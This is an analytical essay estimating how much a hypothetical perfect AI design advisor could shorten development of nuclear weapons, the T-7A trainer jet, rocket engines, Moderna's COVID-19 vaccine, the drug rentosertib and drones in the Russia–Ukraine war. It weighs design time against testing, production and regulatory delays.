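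Preparing a test also takes an estimated 24 to 36 months, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 38*, or 18 to 36 according to Wallace. Part of that time is needed for safety. In December 1970, an underground test called Baneberry cracked the surface and released a radioactive cloud that contaminated 86 workers. Testing stopped for six months, and investigators found that geologists had missed a fault and weak, waterlogged clay near the shaft. An oracle could plan the measurements needed to find such hazards, but crews would still have to drill the hole and take the samples.

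### AI and untested designs

The laboratories have used AI in the weapons programme since 2017, and Williams told the Senate committee that NNSA would spend about $600 million on AI in 2026. The laboratories use it alongside the older physics codes, for weapons design and for detecting nuclear materials. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at all three laboratories to use. Wright expects AI to produce more robust designs that are probably also cheaper and easier to manufacture. If that happens, AI could shorten production as well as design.

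It's less clear how far AI can extend simulation beyond past tests. Generous and colleagues point to a weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, and they treat weather as representative of the complex physics in modern weapons. But weather models are trained on decades of daily measurements, whereas American data on nuclear explosions stop in 1992. A model trained on old tests, or on simulations that match them, could very quickly search for small improvements. For a radically new weapon, the model would have the same problem as the two theories in the invented example, unless subcritical and laser experiments happened to supply the missing measurements.

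An oracle's design advice is assumed to be correct, but whether a government would act on it without an explosive test probably depends on how unusual the design is. American practice suggests that officials would accept a modest change to a tested warhead based on simulation and component tests, since they have done so for over thirty years. They might accept a simple new design with a very wide margin, as they did in 1945. They would probably want an explosive test of an intricate new design, and so might the rivals the weapon was supposed to deter.

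An explosive test wouldn't necessarily delay the weapon much, because a state could prepare the test site during the two or three years it spent building the first units. If the design needed new pits in large numbers, the United States would have to wait until the 2030s for the factory anyway. Reusing pits from retired warheads could avoid that wait, but the oracle would then have to design the weapon around them.

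## Aircraft and rocket engines designed by computer

American nuclear laboratories mostly simulate warheads they tested decades ago, while aircraft makers have tried to use computer models to avoid prototypes and rework on entirely new designs. The best-known case is the T-7A Red Hawk, a training jet that Boeing and the Swedish company Saab designed for the US Air Force. The first prototype flew in December 2016, less than three years after design began, and its parts fitted together almost perfectly. Ten years later, the T-7A has still not entered service, though it could in 2027, according to *Too easy to fly?* (Seck, 2026).

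### How Boeing designed the T-7A

Digital engineering means building a detailed computer model of a product and using it for design, analysis, manufacture and maintenance. On the T-7A, engineers fed the shapes of the parts straight into programs that calculate stress and heat, so if a part would bend out of place, they could correct it before anyone made it. Production and maintenance engineers also saw the design early. On previous programmes they saw little of it until the first parts were on order, according to the National Academies' *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025).

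Suppliers drilled the fastener holes before delivering the parts, whereas workers usually drill them by hand during assembly. This works only if every part matches the model closely. Workers took 30 minutes to join the front fuselage, designed in St Louis, to the rear fuselage, designed in Sweden, including the electrical connections. A first join normally takes days. The aircraft's outer surface differed from the model by at most 0.007 inches (0.18 millimetres), compared with a quarter of an inch on earlier prototypes.

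Boeing says the method cut assembly hours on the test aircraft by 80%. But an aircraft that matches its model may still not meet the customer's requirements. GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023) reports that government inspectors found over 8,000 differences between the test aircraft and the contract specifications.

The models also correctly predicted how the structure would behave in ground tests and how the aircraft would fly, except at the highest angles of attack, when the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle.

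### Planned and actual dates

| Event | 2010 estimate | 2018 plan | January 2023 plan | Actual date or latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development starts | November 2012 | September 2018 | – | September 2018 |
| Developmental testing ends | – | – | August 2024 | April 2028 for most tests, May 2029 for the rest |
| Approval for low-rate production | September 2016 | December 2023 | February 2025 | 23 April 2026 |
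| Initial operational capability | July 2017 | March 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 |
| Decision on full-rate production | September 2017 | September 2025 | January 2027 | January 2029 |

The three sets of plans come from GAO's 2023 report. The production approval and the 2027 goal come from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C*. The new dates come from GAO's 2026 assessment, with the testing dates reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026) and the full-rate production date in MiGFlug's *T-7A Full-Rate Production Slips to 2029*.

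The T-7A is about a decade late by the 2010 estimate, but most of that delay was unrelated to its design. Development started 70 months later than planned, after the Air Force put other spending first. Measured against the 2018 plan, which is a fairer standard, production approval came 28 months late, and the decision on full-rate production will come 40 months late if the latest forecast holds. The Air Force also intends to declare initial capability before it finishes developmental testing.

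Boeing's new presidential aircraft, the VC-25B, is too different for a close comparison, but it suggests that Boeing can run late with or without digital design. GAO reports that the VC-25B programme had no requirement for digital engineering and that Boeing is almost three years behind the current schedule.

### Whether a better designer would have avoided the delays

The escape system caused the best-documented delay. When a pilot ejects, an explosive cord shatters the canopy, rockets push out the seat, and software controls when the parachute opens. In 2016 the Air Force tightened its safety rule to allow at most a 5% chance of even a moderate injury, such as concussion. Early tests suggested that the blast from the cord would cause concussion in more than 20% of ejections. The cord lay coiled directly above the pilot's head, which reduced the risk of large pieces of canopy hitting the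 pilot but concentrated the blast there.

A more detailed model of the aircraft would not have solved this, because there was little data on how blast pressure injures the brain in a space as small as a cockpit. Flawless advice would still have included a safe design. The engineers expected fairly small changes to be enough, and a test in February 2023 showed that using less explosive greatly reduced the pressure. But 15 months had passed since the previous test, partly because Boeing and the Air Force disagreed about how to apply the injury standard. A design that was safe under either interpretation would have avoided that disagreement.

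The Air Force would still have wanted proof that the escape system worked. In a sled test, a crew propels a cockpit along a track and ejects dummies fitted with instruments. Officials said in 2023 that they needed at least seven more of these tests and planned one every three months, so seven would have taken 21 months. *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test* (Comoglio, 2026) reported in November that the Air Force had completed the final test, a simulated ejection at 550 knots, about 45 months after the February 2023 test. A perfect escape system would have needed some of the same tests, but crews could have run them while Boeing built the aircraft.

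Of the causes of delay, flight software is the one a better designer would most clearly have removed. At high angles of attack, especially at low speed, air flowed over the aircraft unexpectedly and the wings moved when they should not have. An engineer on the programme told GAO that this is hard to predict with either wind tunnels or computer models. Boeing loaded a software fix for one such fault, a sudden wing drop. Boeing and the Air Force both had an interest in defending digital design, and Aviation Week reported that both denied the fault had delayed the programme.

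GAO's later findings are less favourable. In 2023 Air Force experts expected Boeing to need five or six more versions of the flight software, each taking about six months, or 30 to 36 months in total. Each version would be another cycle of building, testing and fixing. A flawless first version would have made the others unnecessary, but test pilots would still have had to fly the aircraft to its limits once. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, warned in its report for 2025 that most of the remaining tests could still force changes to the software and flight controls.

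Those tests also require aircraft that can fly. Between October 2019 and February 2023, Boeing completed only 42% of 794 planned test flights, or about 333, because of weather, maintenance and operational problems. It kept one prototype flying by taking parts from the other. At that pace, the two prototypes would have needed more than four and a half years to complete the remaining 460 or so flights. An oracle could have reduced the number of repeat flights and identified the right spare parts, but it could not have provided mechanics or improved the weather. In 2026 GAO still listed maintenance staffing and a lack of spares among the reasons for the latest delay.

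Suppliers can make bad parts even when the design is correct. In February 2024 Boeing reported that poor-quality parts and supply problems were delaying a T-7 test aircraft and the start of production by months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-7 Red Hawk Moves into Production with $219M Contract to Boeing*.

The second problem was missing information. By January 2023 Boeing had given the Air Force only about a third of the required parts list, more than three years late. It also failed to obtain data from its suppliers on "critical characteristics", according to a Naval Postgraduate School summary (2026) of a Breaking Defense investigation. These are features of a part that, if defective, could endanger people or cause the aircraft to fail, and the Air Force needs the data to set safe operating limits. Complete design advice would include this information from the start, so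 an oracle would have helped more here than with the bad parts.

The contract made most of these problems harder to fix. It set a fixed price, and by September 2022 Boeing had recorded more than $1 billion in losses on the programme. Boeing and the Air Force still disagree about what maintenance data Boeing must provide, according to Breaking Defense. The contract also didn't give the Air Force direct access to Boeing's models, so the Air Force has no performance simulation of its own trainer. An oracle could have advised the Air Force to buy that access in 2018, but that would have been advice about procurement rather than design, and Boeing might have charged more.

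The 2018 plan allows a rough estimate of the total saving. It scheduled 90 months from the contract to initial capability, with the main design review after the first 24. If an oracle had removed those 24 months and every later delay, the programme would have taken 66 months. It will actually take 100 to 111 months if the T-7A reaches initial capability in 2027, so the oracle would have made it 1.5 to 1.7 times faster. The estimate is generous in assuming that the oracle would also have prevented delays from weather and bad parts, but the 66 months probably include time for correcting faults that a flawless design would not have had.

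An oracle could also have made it safer to start production early. Boeing began making production parts in March 2022, four years before the Air Force approved production, mainly to keep its suppliers busy. GAO objected because later tests could force changes to finished aircraft. A similar overlap between testing and production on the F-35 fighter had added $1.4 billion in retrofitting costs. With a flawless design, the Air Force might have ordered aircraft years sooner. It would still have had to wait for the full fleet, because the first four yearly purchases are for 14, 23, 36 and 42 aircraft, which total about a third of the 351 it wants.

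The National Academies committee is more optimistic about design tools. It thinks better use of digital engineering might have revealed the ejection-seat and stability problems earlier, and it sees nothing specific to the T-7A that would prevent other programmes from getting the same benefits. But it accepts that models are less reliable near the limits of an aircraft's performance. Its case for earlier detection is stronger for the stability problem than for the escape system, where basic data on injuries were lacking.

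### The fighter demonstrator and the F-47

In 2020 the US Air Force said it had already built and flown a demonstrator for its next fighter, and credited digital engineering with the speed of the work. A demonstrator is an aircraft built to test ideas and technology, so it need not carry weapons, last for decades or be practical to produce in quantity.

Frank Kendall, who became Air Force secretary the following year, was much less impressed by the method. In May 2023 he called digital engineering "over-hyped" and said it saved about 20% in time and money, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He also said that all-new technology needs at least as much real-world testing as before. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Boss Gives Reality Check On “Over-Hyped” Digital Engineering Revolution*, Kendall had tried to find good data and offered the 20% only "as a ballpark number". He also recalled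 companies claiming during the F-35's design that engineering was now so good that they no longer needed tests.

A 20% saving would cut a twelve-year programme by about two years and five months. An oracle should save more time, because digital engineering still relies on human designers and imperfect models. Kendall's estimate is more useful as a warning that little of the time saved in design may carry through to the final schedule.

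The new fighter is now the Boeing F-47. Kendall paused the programme in the summer of 2024 because the Air Force lacked the money for both it and other priorities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Air Force Secretary Didn’t Include NGAD in His 2026 Budget Plan*. President Trump announced the F-47 in March 2025. It had entered engineering development by July 2026 and is due to fly for the first time in 2028, according to Stassis (2026), *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight*.

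The first F-47 should therefore fly about eight years after the Air Force announced the demonstrator. The pause accounts for well under a year of that. Secrecy makes it hard to tell what took up the rest, but some of it may have gone into developing technology that the demonstrator did not include. A general responsible for the programme said it entered engineering development with "unprecedented maturity", so the early work may still save time.

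The Air Force had earlier hoped to receive the fighters by 2030. In Military Times' *US Air Force eyes NGAD deliveries by 2030. Can it be done?*, the analyst Venable thought deliveries would more likely than not slip into the next decade. A first flight in 2028 would leave at most two years for flight testing and the first deliveries under the original goal. The T-7A, a much simpler aircraft, took almost seven years to go from its first prototype flight to the delivery of a test aircraft to the Air Force, including 21 months waiting for a contract.

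The US Army is using digital engineering on a new transport aircraft, the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft. According to GAO, the programme received two virtual prototypes in July 2025 but does not expect a real one to fly until early 2028, about two and a half years later. The Army wants to start production 18 months sooner than planned, although its own analysis found that existing problems could delay production by up to 18 months. The aircraft is gaining weight, and bringing forward the first physical prototype has left less time to reduce it.

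### Rocket engines generated by software

LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, has automated more of the design work. Its software turns specifications such as thrust and propellants into the complete shape of a rocket engine. A 3D printer then makes the engine in metal, without the moulds that casting requires, and a test crew fires it on a stand.

Printing makes fast design more valuable. Suppose engineers take eight weeks to design an engine, and printing and firing it take another four. Software that designs it in a day would cut the cycle from twelve weeks to just over four, making it almost three times faster. If making and firing the engine took 40 weeks with conventional tooling, the same software would cut the cycle from 48 weeks to about 40, making it only 1.2 times faster. An oracle would speed up work most where factories can already make a new design quickly.

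An engine that has fired successfully on a test stand is far from ready to fly. A short test mainly shows that the chamber and nozzle survive and that the propellants burn steadily. A large rocket usually also needs pumps, valves and controls that work together while the vehicle shakes, and the engine must run for the whole flight. The factory then has to make more engines that behave like the first.

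Reliability takes many firings to prove. Suppose each firing succeeds or fails independently, with a 99% chance of success. To be 95% confident that an engine is at least that reliable from successful firings alone, engineers need a number n for which

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n = 299.

At one firing a day, this would take about ten months. For 90% reliability, engineers would need only 29 firings, which would take about a month. A state might accept 90% for a cheap missile, since it could launch a few extra, but not for a rocket carrying a crew. Engineers can reduce the number of firings by testing individual parts and drawing on experience with similar engines, though an unusual shape generated by software may resemble few existing engines. If the design were flawless, most of the remaining doubt would concern manufacturing, and the best way to address it would be to fire engines built in the actual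 factory.

### What faster simulation speeds up

AI can also speed up the simulations that human designers use. *The right roadmap to defense innovation in space*, a January 2026 opinion piece in GovExec, says that AI models trained on physical data can do in about a second what used to take six to eight hours of computing, with little loss of accuracy. At one second each, 1,000 seven-hour simulations run one after another would take 17 minutes instead of 292 days.

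The actual saving is usually smaller, because engineers can run many simulations at the same time. The main benefit is being able to compare thousands of designs instead of a handful. But as with AI models of warheads, the training data limit what a model can predict. If older simulations didn't predict the T-7A's unexpected airflow, a model trained on them probably wouldn't either. The article recommends building physical laws into the models, which should help, though engineers would still have to check the results in flight tests.

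The article predicts shorter weapons development cycles, noting that Chinese electric-car companies have halved the time they take to develop a new vehicle. It doesn't show how much of that came from AI, and a carmaker can usually test a prototype more easily than a missile maker can. Reports that AI has cut Chinese weapons development from years to months also mean little unless they identify which stage became faster. Cutting a simulation campaign from two years to two months would fit that description, even if the weapon still needed five more years of testing and factory preparation.

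## Vaccines and drugs designed in days or months

Boeing was still rewriting the T-7A's flight software years after the first prototype flew, so its design time and testing time are hard to separate. They are much easier to separate for the COVID-19 vaccine from Moderna, an American biotechnology company. Moderna finished the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence, and the public began receiving the same design that December. In effect, Moderna had design advice that needed no changes, but it couldn't know that during the eleven months in between.

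### Two days of design in an eleven-month project

The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for the body's cells to make the spike protein found on the virus's surface. The immune system then learns to attack that protein. Most of the dates below come from *Testimony of Dr. Stephen Hoge* (2021), which Hoge, Moderna's president, gave to Congress. The date of the finished design comes from Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020), and the start date of the large trial comes from a scientific review, *SARS-CoV-2*.

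| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making the first batch for human use | 13 January–7 February | 25 | 7% |
| Checking the batch and preparing the first trial | 7 February–16 March | 38 | 11% |
| Small trials, until the large one began | 16 March–27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Large trial, until the final results | 27 July–30 November | 126 | 37% |
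| Government review | 30 November–18 December | 18 | 5% |

An oracle that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days, or 0.6% of the schedule, which by the critical-path calculation would have made development only 1.006 times faster.

The small trials looked for side effects and measured antibodies. Phase 1 results covered only eight people by mid-May and 45 by July. Phase 2 enrolled another 600, and Moderna began the large Phase 3 trial before Phase 2 had finished. In May, Moderna was still estimating its factory output from an expected dose of 50 micrograms. The Phase 3 trial used 100 micrograms, according to the European Academy of Neurology's *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine*, so the same amount of material would make half as many doses. An oracle could have specified the dose in January, which might have saved more time than designing the molecule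 faster.

### Waiting for infections and side effects

Phase 3 had 30,420 volunteers, according to the University of Washington (2021). Half received the vaccine and half a placebo, in two injections 28 days apart. Researchers then waited for people to catch the virus in ordinary life. They counted only infections that began at least two weeks after the second injection, so nobody's infection counted for the first six weeks. The final analysis had 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, as European Pharmaceutical Review's *Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is 94 percent effective according to trial results* reports. With groups of equal size, the vaccine's efficacy was

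1 − 11/185 ≈ 0.94, or 94%.

A trial needs far fewer cases to show that a vaccine works at all if the vaccine is very good. If the first ten cases are all in the placebo group, the probability of that result with a useless vaccine is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A better vaccine design can therefore shorten the wait for enough cases.

Superhuman design advice can't shorten the wait for side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted at least half the volunteers to have two months of follow-up after their last injection, because some reactions appear only weeks later, according to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). Even if half the volunteers had received their first injection on the trial's first day, the 28 days between injections and the two months of follow-up would have lasted until about 24 October. Enrolment, analysis and any further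 wait for infections took at most the other five weeks.

The FDA authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer a week before Moderna's. Every company had access to the sequence at the same time and had to run the same kind of trial, so designing a vaccine a few days faster could not give anyone much of a lead.

Production doesn't have its own row in the table because Moderna prepared for it during the trials. It signed deals with two contract manufacturers in May and June, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and the US government committed up to $955 million to the vaccine's development. A missile maker would take the same risk by ordering factory tooling before the prototype had flown. The vaccine worked, and Moderna delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of December.

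Supplying most of the country took longer. In February 2021 Hoge expected to deliver 300 million doses, enough for 150 million people, by the end of July, more than 18 months after the design was ready. Filling vials had become a bottleneck, and Moderna proposed putting up to 15 doses in each one, a change an oracle could have suggested earlier.

### The research behind the quick design

The two days of design relied on decades of earlier work. In the 1960s doctors tested a vaccine against RSV, a virus that can kill young children, and it made the disease worse. Barney Graham, a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), later found part of the reason, according to the NIH's *That Record-Breaking Sprint to Create a COVID-19 Vaccine*. Killing the virus to make the vaccine had changed it into the shape it takes after entering a cell, so the resulting antibodies could not block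 infection.

Graham and other researchers then learned to hold such proteins in their earlier shape. For coronaviruses, changing two building blocks of the spike was enough, and the method worked in mice against MERS, a related disease. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) reports that the researchers made the same two changes to the new virus's spike within 24 hours, without a new experiment to check them.

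Moderna had also prepared. It had raised over $5 billion in ten years, started building a factory in 2016, and made more than 100 batches of mRNA for human trials in the two years before the pandemic. It had tested mRNA vaccines on more than 2,000 healthy volunteers in nine trials.

The 0.6% figure therefore greatly understates the share of the work that went into finding out what to make. If the project began when Moderna was founded in 2010, it took about 131 months. An oracle that made the first ten years unnecessary would have left 11 months, making the project almost 12 times faster. That estimate of the speedup is far too high, because Moderna also spent those years building a factory and training people. A company without the factory and trained staff could hardly have made its first batch in 25 days, even if it had received the finished design in January 2020. A more conventional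 vaccine made from the protein itself would also have been slower, since Corbett and colleagues say that preparing the cells and the first clinical-grade protein typically takes more than a year.

### Faster trials with the same design

Moderna could have overlapped the trials more. If it had begun Phase 3 on 18 May, when it announced the first antibody results, and everything else had taken as long as it did, authorisation would have come 70 days earlier, around 9 October. But starting then would have risked testing the wrong dose on 30,000 people.

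A bolder option was to infect volunteers deliberately. Suppose researchers had given 50 people the vaccine and 50 a placebo, then exposed them all to the virus. If 60% of the placebo group had caught it and the vaccine had prevented 94% of infections, there would have been about 30 cases in the placebo group and two in the vaccine group. The trial would have lasted nine weeks: 28 days between injections, two weeks for immunity to develop and three weeks of observation. If it had started alongside Phase 2 on 29 May, it would have finished at the end of July, four months before the real results.

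Supporters of trials that deliberately infect volunteers argue that adults may accept a risk for others' benefit, and that people also die because of delay. Nearly half a million Americans had died of COVID-19 by February 2021. But doctors had no reliable cure in 2020, and researchers would first have had to prepare the virus and find a dose that infected people predictably. They would probably have chosen young, healthy volunteers, whose results might not apply to the old people most at risk.

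Small trials also miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once among 50 vaccinated people is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

The FDA would still have needed two months of follow-up on a large group. Given when Phase 3 started, deliberately infecting volunteers could have saved at most five weeks, the time not taken up by injections and follow-up, unless the government had released the vaccine before the safety data were complete.

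Moderna had finished designing its vaccine more than a week before the first confirmed American case, according to The Week's *Coronavirus*. A government could have offered the vaccine to care-home residents in the summer, before the trial ended, although there would have been few doses because the manufacturing deals dated only from May and June. If many more people had been offered it, volunteers might have refused to risk getting a placebo, and researchers would have struggled to learn how well the vaccine worked.

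The main argument against early release was that an earlier vaccine, against RSV, had made children sicker. Corbett and colleagues looked for the same effect by giving mice doses too weak to protect them fully and then infecting them. They found no sign of worse disease, but a result in mice was not enough to justify injecting millions of healthy people. Early release looks much better now that the vaccine is known to work, and a government with good reason to trust an oracle could have made that judgement in January.

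### Rentosertib

Drugs for slow diseases take longer to test than vaccines. Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it.

Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that Insilico took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate. Insilico puts the usual time at two and a half to four years, so by its own figures it saved about 12 to 30 months. The AI's first molecules blocked TNIK well, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so chemists had to make and test improved versions.

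After safety tests in healthy people, Insilico Medicine gave 71 patients in China the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks and measured how much air they could force out of their lungs after a deep breath. The company's *AI Meets IPF* reports these results for the highest once-daily dose.

| Group | Patients | Average change (ml) | 95% confidence interval (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 | 10.9 to 185.9 |
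| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 | −116.1 to 75.6 |

A gain of about 80 ml is enough to matter to patients, according to a 2026 review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, calls the improvement statistically significant compared with placebo, but the published figures don't clearly support this. The difference between the groups is 118.7 ml, and combining their margins of error gives

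√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml.

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about −11 to 249 ml, a range that includes zero benefit. A fuller analysis could narrow the range, but this trial was mainly a test of safety and was too small to show whether the drug works. Some patients stopped treatment, mostly because of liver problems or diarrhoea, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

Insilico skipped the usual larger Phase II trial and went straight to Phase III in China. It plans to enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks, and it announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had taken a dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Full results therefore can't arrive before September 2027. The earlier trial enrolled about eight patients a month. At that rate, enrolment in the new trial would take more than three years, and the trial would finish in early 2031. Using more hospitals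 would shorten enrolment but not the year of treatment.

The last patient in the earlier trial finished in August 2024, 25 months before the first dose in Phase III. Faster design would not have shortened this gap, which was longer than the 18 months the company spent finding the target and designing the drug. The company spent some of the gap analysing the results and preparing a bigger trial, and was also preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2025, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*.

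An oracle might shorten the year of treatment by finding an early sign of long-term benefit. Insilico found that lung function after 12 weeks tended to be better in patients whose blood levels of one scarring-related protein fell. But regulators would want proof that such a change predicts how patients do a year or more later, which would take at least one long trial.

### Whether AI-designed drugs fail less often

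Most drug projects fail, so a company may save more time by avoiding failures than by designing each drug faster. Suppose it tries one drug after another until one works. Discovery takes three years per drug, then a failed drug spends three years in trials and a successful one spends seven. These figures are invented, but the discovery time is within the usual range. If each drug succeeds with probability p, the company should expect (1 − p)/p failures before its first success.

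| Change | Calculation (years) | Expected time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None: one drug in five succeeds | 4 × (3 + 3) + 3 + 7 | 34 |
| Discovery takes one year | 4 × (1 + 3) + 1 + 7 | 24 |
| Two drugs in five succeed | 1.5 × (3 + 3) + 3 + 7 | 19 |
| Every drug succeeds and discovery is instant | 7 | 7 |

Doubling the success rate saves 15 years, while cutting discovery to one year saves 10. Real companies develop many drugs at once, so they wouldn't wait 34 years, but they still pay for the failures. Flawless advice would eliminate both the failures and the discovery time, leaving seven years of trials.

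There is little evidence yet that today's AI raises the success rate. In 2025 Insilico Medicine acknowledged that no drug discovered with AI had successfully completed clinical testing. By July 2026 it had chosen 31 drug candidates, and regulators had cleared 13 of them for human trials. The company can produce candidates quickly, but most have not been in trials long enough to fail. Ren and colleagues note that drugs aimed at the wrong target often fail only in Phase II, years into development. Rentosertib's Phase III trial should therefore be much better evidence than the number of candidates, though it tests only one drug.

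### Differences between clinical and weapons tests

Some weapons tests, such as endurance runs of jet engines, also take a fixed time, but most are easier to schedule than clinical trials. A crew can launch a missile on the day it chooses, whereas Moderna had to wait for its volunteers to catch a virus. Missiles from one factory also vary much less than people do, so engineers can learn more about the rest from each test.

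Governments also accept more risk with weapons, especially in wartime. A vaccine that seriously harmed one healthy person in 1,000 would be a disaster, but a missile that fails one time in ten may still be worth firing. Trials took up about three quarters of the time between the virus's sequence becoming available and the authorisation of Moderna's vaccine. A state at war that trusted its oracle might skip most of the equivalent testing for a weapon, as the United States did when it used the Hiroshima bomb without a full test.

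## Drones in the Russia–Ukraine war

Drone makers in the Russia–Ukraine war already skip most of the testing that slows other weapons. They send new models to the front and change them after seeing how they perform, so superhuman design advice could save much less development time than for other weapons. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites the drone expert Samuel Bendett, who found that the two sides produced new drones and new defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thinks a cycle typically takes a few months and only exceptionally a few weeks.

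### Why small drones change so quickly

The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small four-rotor aircraft that carries an explosive charge. Its pilot steers it into the target using live video from its camera. Makers assemble it from commercial motors, cameras and radios on a simple frame. By May 2023 one Ukrainian group was building 1,000 a month for less than $500 each. At that price, destroying a hundred drones in test flights would cost less than $50,000, so a maker can afford to try ideas that may fail.

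Engineers can also work close to the pilots. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* describes a village house where an engineer from Ukraine's Azov Brigade prepared drones with 3D printers and soldering irons. The brigade works directly with manufacturers, so complaints reach the factory quickly. Some improvements need only new software. One Ukrainian company added a cruise-control function so that a drone keeps flying towards its target after jamming cuts the pilot's connection, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A weapon entirely immune to jamming* (2025).

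Combat then serves as the test. A drone that fails injures no pilot, whereas the T-7A's test crews had to approach the limits of each new software version carefully. Combat also exposes drones to the enemy's real defences, which a test range can only imitate. But the results can be hard to interpret, because when a drone crashes, the pilot may not know whether the cause was a bad part, enemy jamming or jamming by their own side.

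### From radio control to fibre optics

An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link. A jammer transmits a strong signal on the same frequency, so the pilot loses control and the drone crashes. Pilots responded by switching frequencies and adding signal relays, and jamming crews then covered more frequencies. Both sides spent heavily on jammers in 2024. By January 2025, only a small percentage of FPV drones were reaching their targets.

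A fibre-optic drone receives commands and sends video through a thin glass fibre that unwinds from a spool as it flies. Jammers can't affect the link because it doesn't use radio, but the spool makes the drone heavier, slower and easier to shoot down.

| Date | Step | Months from Russia's first large-scale use |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ukrainian developers demonstrate fibre-optic flight to their military | At least 20 before |
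| August 2024 | Russia deploys the drones at scale in its Kursk region | 0 |
| January 2025 | Ukraine's defence ministry is testing them but has signed no contracts | 5 |
| March 2025 | About one in ten Ukrainian drone units uses them effectively | 7 |
| April 2025 | Nets protect some supply roads | 8 |

*Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) describes the 2022 demonstration. Another Ukrainian company proposed a fibre-optic drone in early 2023, but the army did not want it. Ordinary FPV drones still worked well, and a spool with its transmission chip cost up to $2,500, several times the price of the drone.

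Eight months after the Russian deployment, Ukraine still had no complete counter to fibre-optic drones. Videos showed them flying under nets to hit vehicles. Engineers had also tested shotguns, gun turrets and net launchers. The Ukrainian drone commander Robert Brovdi wanted a mobile radar every 2 to 4 kilometres along the front, or 250 to 500 for every 1,000 kilometres, UNITED24 Media reported. Jamming crews can retune their equipment to counter a new radio frequency, but retuning doesn't work against a drone without a radio. Makers also kept improving the drones. By April 2026 some had fibres as long as 50 kilometres, and the Lebanese group Hezbollah was adopting fibre-optic drones, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026).

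Russia kept its advantage for months, but it could not stop Ukraine from getting the same technology, because both sides bought spools from China. Large Russian orders helped cut the price to about $500. One Ukrainian manufacturer discovered that a Chinese factory had been supplying Russia for seven months, and began ordering from the same factory.

Better design advice would have done little for Ukraine here, because its engineers already had a working design. Its army needed a forecast that jamming would soon justify the extra cost, and needed to believe it. The head of one drone company says an effective solution usually takes six months to a year to get from the front line to a state order. If the army had accepted the 2023 proposal and taken a full year, it could have placed orders by early 2024, about six months before Russia's large deployment.

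Ukraine's developers had instead expected machine vision, in which software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, to solve the jamming problem. Ukraine announced its first tender for such drones in the summer of 2024, but the technology was not fully proven by January 2025. Russia worked on both approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of uranium enrichment. An oracle could have told Ukraine which approach would work first.

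### Shahed drones and interceptors

Russia's long-range attacks rely on the Shahed-136, an Iranian propeller drone that carries a roughly 50-kilogram warhead hundreds of miles. Russia first used it in Ukraine in September 2022 and now builds its own versions, called Geran. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces changes to the drone's design through recovered wreckage and intelligence reports.

The drone navigates partly by satellite, so Ukraine jams the satellite signals. Russia responded with an antenna that has several elements and can cancel interference from different directions. An antenna with n elements can resist n − 1 sources of interference. Antennas on Russian drones had four elements in 2023, eight by January 2025 and 16 by March 2025, which raised the number of jammers needed to overwhelm them from four to 16.

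An oracle could have prevented at least one mistake. A Russian eight-element antenna apparently consisted of two four-element units side by side. According to what appears to be a Russian technical report, this arrangement was the reason for Ukraine's success in stopping Geran drones. The share stopped rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May. Gerans had a better, circular arrangement by January 2025. However, CSIS isn't sure that the faulty antenna was ever fitted to Gerans, so Ukraine's success may have had other causes.

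| Change to the drone | First seen | In wide use | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-phone modem | November 2023 | June 2025 | 19 |
| Radio network linking the drones | Summer 2025 | Early 2026 | 5–9 |
| Jet engine | January 2024 | July 2026 | 30 |

The modem was probably first used to locate Ukrainian defences, since a drone that suddenly stopped transmitting had presumably encountered one. The first known example was in a 3D-printed box taped to the tail of a production drone.

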